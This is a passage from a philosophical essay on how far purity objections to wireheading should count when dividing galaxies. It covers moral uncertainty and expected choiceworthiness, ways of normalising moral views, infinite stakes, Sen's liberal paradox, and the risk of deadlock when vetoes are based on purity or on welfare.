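Such an objector may agree to live behind a barrier and still have a purity objection, even though her agreement could suggest that only knowing about the wireheads bothered her. She may have agreed because the hedonists were going to make wireheads whatever she did. Similarly, a man who can't stop a war may give up reading the news while still objecting to the killing.

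We can find out what she minds by making her choose between two pills. If she takes the white one, the hedonists will go ahead and she will forget about them. If she takes the black one, they will never make any wireheads, but she will believe for the rest of her life that they did. If she mainly wants to avoid distress, she should take the white pill. Taking the black one would mean accepting a lifetime of distress just to prevent wireheads, which would be strong evidence that she objects to the practice itself.

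Many people would hesitate, because they mind both that the wireheads exist and knowing about them. We could then ask how much they would give up for each remedy separately. Suppose an objector would give up three galaxies to forget about the wireheads, and ten to prevent them while believing that they existed. This objector minds the wireheads' existence more than knowing about them, and a barrier deals only with the knowing.

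For a barrier to work, though, somebody has to remember. People who negotiate over the galaxies know what the other side intends to do with them, so they can become ignorant only by having their memories altered. Their descendants might never find out, since light from a galaxy a billion light years away takes a billion years to arrive. An objector might welcome this because it would spare her descendants distress or keep them from temptation, and still think that the wireheads defile the universe her descendants live in.

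Other objectors mind taking part in the practice. They would accept wireheading that happens far away, but they do not want to pay for it, trade with the people who do it or share a government with them. They would not accept being kept ignorant of it, because they need to know about it to stay out of it. At the February 2024 meeting, Nygren made one demand of this kind when he said that the Navajo Nation opposed the use of "federal funds" for burials that affect Native cultures. The government could meet that demand by withdrawing its money, even if a private company went on sending ashes to the Moon.

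## How much weight under moral uncertainty, and what a veto would do

Some objectors would still condemn wireheading if the hedonists moved it out of sight, did less of it and paid for it themselves. A hedonist who wants to ignore these people because she thinks they are mistaken could herself be wrong about ethics, and if wireheading really is a desecration, she is about to fill whole galaxies with it. Some philosophers conclude that she should give purity views weight in proportion to how probable she thinks they are.

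### Averaging over moral views

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend the best-known version of this idea in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). An option's choiceworthiness, in their terms, is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given moral view, and a person's credence in a view is how probable she thinks it is, from 0 to 1. An option's expected choiceworthiness is its average choiceworthiness across all the views she takes seriously, weighted by her credence in each. They think she should generally choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. They compare her to a driver approaching a blind corner who doubts that anyone is crossing the road, but should slow down anyway because hitting somebody would be so much worse than arriving late.

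Suppose the hedonist has a credence of 0.9 in a welfare view, on which allowing wireheading scores +10, and 0.1 in a purity view, on which it scores −X. On both views a ban scores 0. The expected choiceworthiness of allowing it is then

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−X) = 9 − 0.1X.

The ban wins once X is greater than 90. With a credence of only 0.01 in the purity view, X would have to exceed 990. If she learned that wireheading revolts most people, and thought this doubled the odds that the purity view was right, from 1:9 to 2:9, the threshold would fall from 90 to 45.

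The same argument applies to the objectors. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in the purity view and 0.1 in the welfare view has to consider how much happiness a ban would prevent if the welfare view is right. A galaxy could hold a great deal of happiness.

It would be simpler for each of them to follow the view she finds most probable and ignore the rest. MacAskill and colleagues object that the result would depend on how finely she divides her views. Suppose the hedonist realises that her welfare view comes in ten versions, which all favour wireheading but differ in a few rare cases, and she gives each a credence of 0.09. The purity view, at 0.1, is now the most probable, so she has to ban something she is 90 per cent sure is good.

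Even a tiny credence in a non-welfare view can matter when welfare is not at stake. MacAskill and colleagues point out that some views give art and wilderness a value of their own and no reasonable view counts them as bad in themselves, so a person who is unsure whether only welfare matters has some reason to promote them. Similarly, if the hedonists could produce just as much bliss with the same resources in minds that nobody finds degrading, a credence of 0.001 in the purity view would be reason enough to do so.

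Averaging across moral views has an odd result if the purity view treats any number of wirehead galaxies as equally bad. Suppose each galaxy scores +10 on the welfare view, while one or more score −900 in total on the purity view. With 90% credence in the welfare view and 10% in the purity view, the expected choiceworthiness of *n* galaxies is 9*n* − 90. One galaxy is then worse than none, but twenty are better, so the hedonist should make either no wireheads or a great many.

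### Putting the views on one scale

The hedonist also needs a value for X, and she can't get one from the purity view alone. Multiplying all the purity view's scores by a thousand wouldn't change how it ranks the options, but would make it dominate the average.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed putting all moral views on a common scale by treating every view's best option as equally good and every view's worst option as equally bad. The hedonist has only two options, so on each view one would score 1 and the other 0. Allowing wireheading then wins by 0.9 to 0.1, whatever X was.

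If the scale covers every possible option, however, Lockhart's method favours views that sort everything into two categories. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Sophie is 99 per cent sure of a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1 per cent to the view that lying is absolutely wrong. Lockhart's scale treats a lie on the second view as being as bad as ten billion lives of agony on the first, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in the second view is only 0.000001 per cent. A purity view that divides acts into the clean and the defiling would have the same advantage.

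MacAskill and colleagues prefer to give each view's scores the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. Suppose that on a purity view, five of ten options score 0 and the other five −1, while on a welfare view, one option scores +0.5, one −0.5 and the other eight 0. The gap between best and worst is 1 on both views, so Lockhart would count the two gaps equally. Equalising the variance makes the purity view's gap count for less than half as much as the welfare view's.

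Any such scale can also give real catastrophes too little weight. Suppose that on one view a practice tortures a billion minds, while on another it is a harmless pleasure that it would be a slight pity to ban. If the only options are to allow it or ban it, scaling makes the torture and the slight pity equally important. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks only human welfare matters and then comes to believe animal welfare matters too. She would naturally say that humans matter as much as before and that more is now at stake. But a common scale keeps the total at stake fixed, so she would have to say that humans matter less.

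For this reason MacAskill and colleagues use scaling only when there is no fact about how two views compare. Often there seems to be such a fact. For example, it makes sense to say that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong while Jane thinks it is an abomination, and this compares two moral views. A person who is unsure whether sacrilege matters may also know how she would weigh it against suffering if both mattered. If she would accept a broken arm to save a shrine, but not a year of agony, she has a rough value for X.

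People who hold sacred values may refuse to make this comparison. But if they say that sacrilege and suffering can't be compared, they can't also say that sacrilege is enormously worse. If the two can't be compared, the hedonist has to fall back on scaling, which keeps the purity view from dominating the average.

Scaling has a further problem. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that several ways of avoiding comparisons between views, including equal variance, can recommend a series of choices that is worse on every view than the opposite series. For example, suppose someone gives three views a credence of one third each and decides separately about three practices. Each practice scores +1 on two of the views and −3 on the third, with a different view losing each time. If she scales the views separately for each decision, two thirds of her credence favours allowing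 each practice, so she allows all three. The total on every view is then 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, which is worse than if she had banned them all.

### Unlimited stakes

Some people think that no amount of good could justify a desecration. The obvious way to represent their view is to make X infinite. Then 9 − 0.1X is infinitely negative, so the hedonist has given the purity view a veto when she meant only to give it some weight. This would be true even if her credence in the view were one in a billion.

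She could avoid this by giving the view a credence of zero. MacAskill and colleagues think that would be overconfident, because she would have to be certain that nothing could ever change her mind, even if all her intellectual peers came to accept the view after long reflection.

A better reply is that the alternative might be infinitely wrong too. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten people by telling a lie and has a tiny credence that lying is infinitely wrong. He should also have a tiny credence that letting the ten die is infinitely wrong. Since either option might be infinitely bad, neither has a higher expected value than the other. This removes the absolutist's veto, but only because the method no longer recommends either option.

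Views about welfare can also have unlimited stakes. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, compares saving one life for certain with a tiny probability of bringing about infinitely many lives. If those lives would be good and we multiply value by probability, the gamble is worth more. A hedonist could say that a ban on wireheading might prevent infinite bliss, so objectors who rely on infinite stakes have no special advantage over her.

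MacAskill and colleagues have no full solution, and note that the same problem arises without moral uncertainty, as for someone who can't rule out an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. But they suggest two ways to limit the influence of absolutist views. One is to say that, on such a view, lying is always worse than letting people die, but there is no fact about how much worse. The view then contributes only a ranking, as a voter does, and cannot dominate the others.

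Or we might keep the infinite ratio but question what follows from it. If a lie is infinitely worse than a death, either lies matter infinitely more than a utilitarian supposes, or deaths matter infinitely less. If Doug uses the second comparison, absolutism no longer automatically outweighs utilitarianism. Even if he is unsure which comparison is right, he should lie as long as his credence in utilitarianism, compared in the second way, is at least a ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism. MacAskill and colleagues admit that the first comparison seems more natural.

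When the stakes are finite, opposed purity views can partly cancel each other. A ban on wireheading may look like the cautious choice because nobody seems to think it wrong to leave a galaxy alone, but someone might believe that leaving galaxies lifeless spurns a creator's gift. Philosophers have similarly described vegetarianism as the cautious choice. MacAskill and colleagues reply that on some views it is good to create animals with happy lives, and buying meat leads farmers to raise more of them.

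If X is 100, the hedonist's original sum favours the ban by 0 to −1. Suppose she then splits her 0.1 credence in purity views, giving 0.06 to the view that wireheading is a desecration and 0.04 to the view that lifeless galaxies are an equally serious one. Allowing wireheads now scores 9 − 6 = 3, and a ban that leaves the galaxies lifeless scores −4. But if the owners can plant gardens there instead, they avoid both desecrations, so the two views no longer offset each other.

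### Sen's liberal paradox

People might openly let objectors block what they find degrading, instead of giving purity objections some weight. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that even without such a veto, it is hard to reconcile personal liberty with people's wishes about each other. He began with the idea that if you want pink walls, society should let you have them, even if most people would prefer your walls white.

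His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, whom later writers call the Prude and the Lewd. They rank the outcomes as follows.

| | The Prude | The Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | The Prude reads it |
| Middle | The Prude reads it | The Lewd reads it |
| Worst | The Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains both characters' motives. The Prude thinks the book is less dangerous in his own hands than in the Lewd's. The Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy corrupting the Prude even more.

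Sen relied on two principles. According to the principle of liberty, if two outcomes differ only in whether one person reads a book, that person's preference decides which is better. According to the Pareto principle, an outcome is better if everybody prefers it. The paradox follows in three steps:

1. "Nobody reads it" and "the Prude reads it" differ only in what the Prude reads. He prefers not to read it, so by the principle of liberty it is better that nobody reads it.
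2. "The Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in what the Lewd reads. He prefers to read it, so by the principle of liberty it is better that the Lewd reads it.
3. Both of them prefer "the Prude reads it" to "the Lewd reads it". So by the Pareto principle it is better that the Prude reads it.

The Prude reading the book is therefore better than the Lewd reading it, the Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it, and nobody reading it is better than the Prude reading it, so every outcome is worse than one of the others.

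The same problem arises outside this story. Suppose one person has the right to decide between *a* and *b*, and another between *c* and *d*. If the first prefers *a* to *b*, the second prefers *c* to *d*, and everyone prefers *b* to *c* and *d* to *a*, the resulting ranking is again circular. Sen concluded that no rule can satisfy both principles for every possible set of preferences, even if only two people have rights and each has just one. According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has since extended the result to people who describe the same events differently. Hedonists and purity objectors do this when they describe a wirehead's state as bliss or as defilement.

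We can replace the book with the only machine for making wireheads. The objectors would most like nobody to use it, but they would rather use it once themselves, solemnly, than leave it to the hedonists. The hedonists would rather use it than have nobody use it, but they would most like the objectors to use it.

### Ways out of the paradox

The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied in 1974 that people can give up their rights, which Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes as alienable rights. If the Prude insists on not reading the book, the Lewd will use his own right and read it, which is what the Prude wants least. So the Prude waives his right and reads it himself. This removes the first step of the argument, so the circle no longer forms. As in moral trade, the objector gives something up to get what he wants, in this case by reading a book he detests.

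Julian Blau (1975) attributed the circle to the two people's preferences. The Prude minds the Lewd reading the book more than he minds reading it himself, and the Lewd cares more about getting the Prude to read it than about reading it himself. Blau called such people meddlesome, and proposed suspending the right to decide when both are. The circle arises only when both meddle, though the proposal still seems hard on the Lewd, who can lose his freedom to read partly because someone else is a meddler. A hedonist who only wants to be left alone would rather use the machine himself than have the objectors use it, so the third step of the argument fails.

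Relying on people to be so easy-going would be risky. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* finds a version of the paradox in the republican account of freedom, and argues that republicans cannot easily escape it by assuming that people lack the troublesome preferences. On that account, people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, so being left alone only because the neighbours are not meddlesome does not count as freedom in this sense.

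Nozick thought that Sen had misunderstood rights. He held that a right lets a person decide some feature of the world, and that society ranks only the possibilities that remain. The Prude decides not to read the book and the Lewd decides to read it, which leaves society nothing to rank. The Lewd ends up with the book, although both men would prefer the Prude to have it. They may sign a contract for the Prude to read it instead, but until they do, their rights take priority over their shared preference. Suzumura recounts how economists later developed Nozick's idea by treating rights as moves that players may make in a game.

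Sen also thought that unanimous preferences should sometimes give way. In 1976 he suggested that people could choose which of their preferences should count. The Prude might say that he would rather read the book than see the Lewd read it, but that what the Lewd reads is none of his business. If he withdraws that preference, the third step of the argument fails and the Lewd may read the book. This resembles Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences, except that the Prude excludes his own preference. Someone who believes that desecration is everybody's business would not withdraw theirs.

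Other critics, Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham, replied that liberals have no general presumption in favour of free choice when one person's choices affect other people's welfare. Sen (1971) answered that this kind of liberalism protects a person's freedom "only so long as nobody else objects", and called it an "empty box". A purity veto would have the same effect. Letting the Prude block the Lewd from reading the book avoids the circle by taking away the Lewd's liberty. The only question left is whether the Prude will read it, and he will not.

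### When every option is sacrilege to someone

Suppose the Lewd also has a veto, and believes that leaving a masterpiece unread is sacrilege. Then no outcome is allowed, because the Prude vetoes the Lewd reading the book, the Lewd vetoes leaving it unread, and the Prude's right to choose his own reading rules out making him read it.

The same thing can happen with a cluster of stars. One group believes wireheads would defile it. Another accepts biological wireheads but believes uploads of any kind are an affront to human nature. A third believes the heavens are holy and no living body may settle there. A fourth believes God commanded his creatures to fill the heavens with minds, so leaving the cluster empty would be disobedience. If each group has a veto, they can't fill the cluster with wireheads, uploads or ordinary settlers, and they can't leave it empty. Dividing the cluster doesn't help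 if each group objects to even a trace of what it condemns. Delaying the decision doesn't help either, because the cluster stays empty in the meantime, which overrides the fourth group's veto.

The risk that vetoes block every use grows quickly with the number of groups. Suppose there are ten possible uses of the cluster, including leaving it empty, and each group has a 5 per cent chance of vetoing each use, independently of the others. The chance that at least one use survives is about 99 per cent with 20 groups, but about 6 per cent with 100. Real groups would share many of their objections, which would leave more uses open, but some would also object to more than 5 per cent of uses, which would leave fewer.

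Letting the gravest objection prevail could break a deadlock between vetoes. But that would require comparing the objections, and each would then have only weight rather than a veto.

### A veto for welfare

A veto based on welfare can cause deadlock too. If anyone could block a use of resources that left them worse off than some alternative, nobody could divide the galaxies, since any galaxy that goes to one person could have gone to another.

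A more promising rule would forbid only uses of resources that cause severe suffering to identifiable victims, meaning present or future beings who themselves suffer. Brian Tomasik makes a similarly limited demand in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. He has serious reservations about human colonisation of space, but would let others pursue it because they care about it so much, and hopes that in return they will maintain safeguards against suffering. Colonists could then build almost anything that does not hurt anybody.

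Even the limited rule can fail. Suppose two colonies of minds on a remote moon have a disease that causes unbearable pain. There is only enough power to treat one colony, and help cannot arrive for years, so the other will suffer severely. The rule permits only killing everybody painlessly, which is monstrous if they want to live. If we add a veto on killing, no option is permitted.

In such a case, though, people at least know what to compare. If one colony has 500 members and the other 300, and every member suffers equally, treating the larger one leaves fewer people in pain. People who disagree about what is sacred have no similar way to decide whether settling the star cluster is worse than leaving it empty.

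The limited rule also cannot forbid every use of an unsettled galaxy. Nobody is there to suffer, so the owners may leave it empty unless people elsewhere desperately need its resources. Giving this veto to more groups forbids nothing new, because they can all use it only against severe suffering. With purity vetoes, each new group might forbid something that all the others allow.

But purity objectors could try to use the limited rule themselves. Suppose an objector is in such anguish at the thought of wireheads that she can hardly eat or sleep. She is an identifiable victim, and her suffering is severe. If the rule counts her suffering, people have a veto over anything they find sufficiently appalling. Defenders of the rule could follow Hart and exclude suffering that comes only from disapproval of what others do, but they would have to argue for that exclusion separately. They must also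 say how bad suffering has to be to count as severe, and any threshold will be partly arbitrary.

The purity side can reply, more basically, that the limits assume what is in dispute. Suppose a believer thinks it would be worse to destroy the last copy of a scripture than to cause someone an hour of agony. Under the limited rule, the hour of agony may block a use of resources, but the destruction of the scripture may not. She will say that the rule isn't a neutral way to settle disagreements, because it puts suffering above sacrilege.

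Defenders of the rule can answer that almost everyone, including most people who make purity objections, thinks severe suffering is bad. Someone who is unsure about ethics might be 99% confident that it is wrong to torture a mind for fun, but only 10% confident that it is wrong to make a blissful one. This is a good reason to give suffering more weight, but a weaker argument for a veto, because people can agree that suffering is bad without agreeing that nothing could outweigh it. Agreement is also an unreliable guide, since it could once have supported a veto on interracial marriage.

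Purity objectors could also ask for a veto only over grave damage to particular things that people already revere, such as the Temple Mount or the Moon. Vetoes this narrow would seldom rule out every option, so the danger of deadlock counts against broad vetoes, whatever they protect. But a narrow veto would not satisfy someone who wants no wireheads anywhere, and two groups that revere the same site could still block each other.

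The rule against severe suffering also has a justification that does not depend on avoiding deadlock. The minds that would suffer in a distant galaxy, like the captives on the hunter's planet, may have no say when people divide it up, and a veto would protect them even if no negotiator cared about them. Believers can ask for the same protection for a scripture or a deity, so defenders of the rule still have to argue that only beings who can fare well or badly need it.
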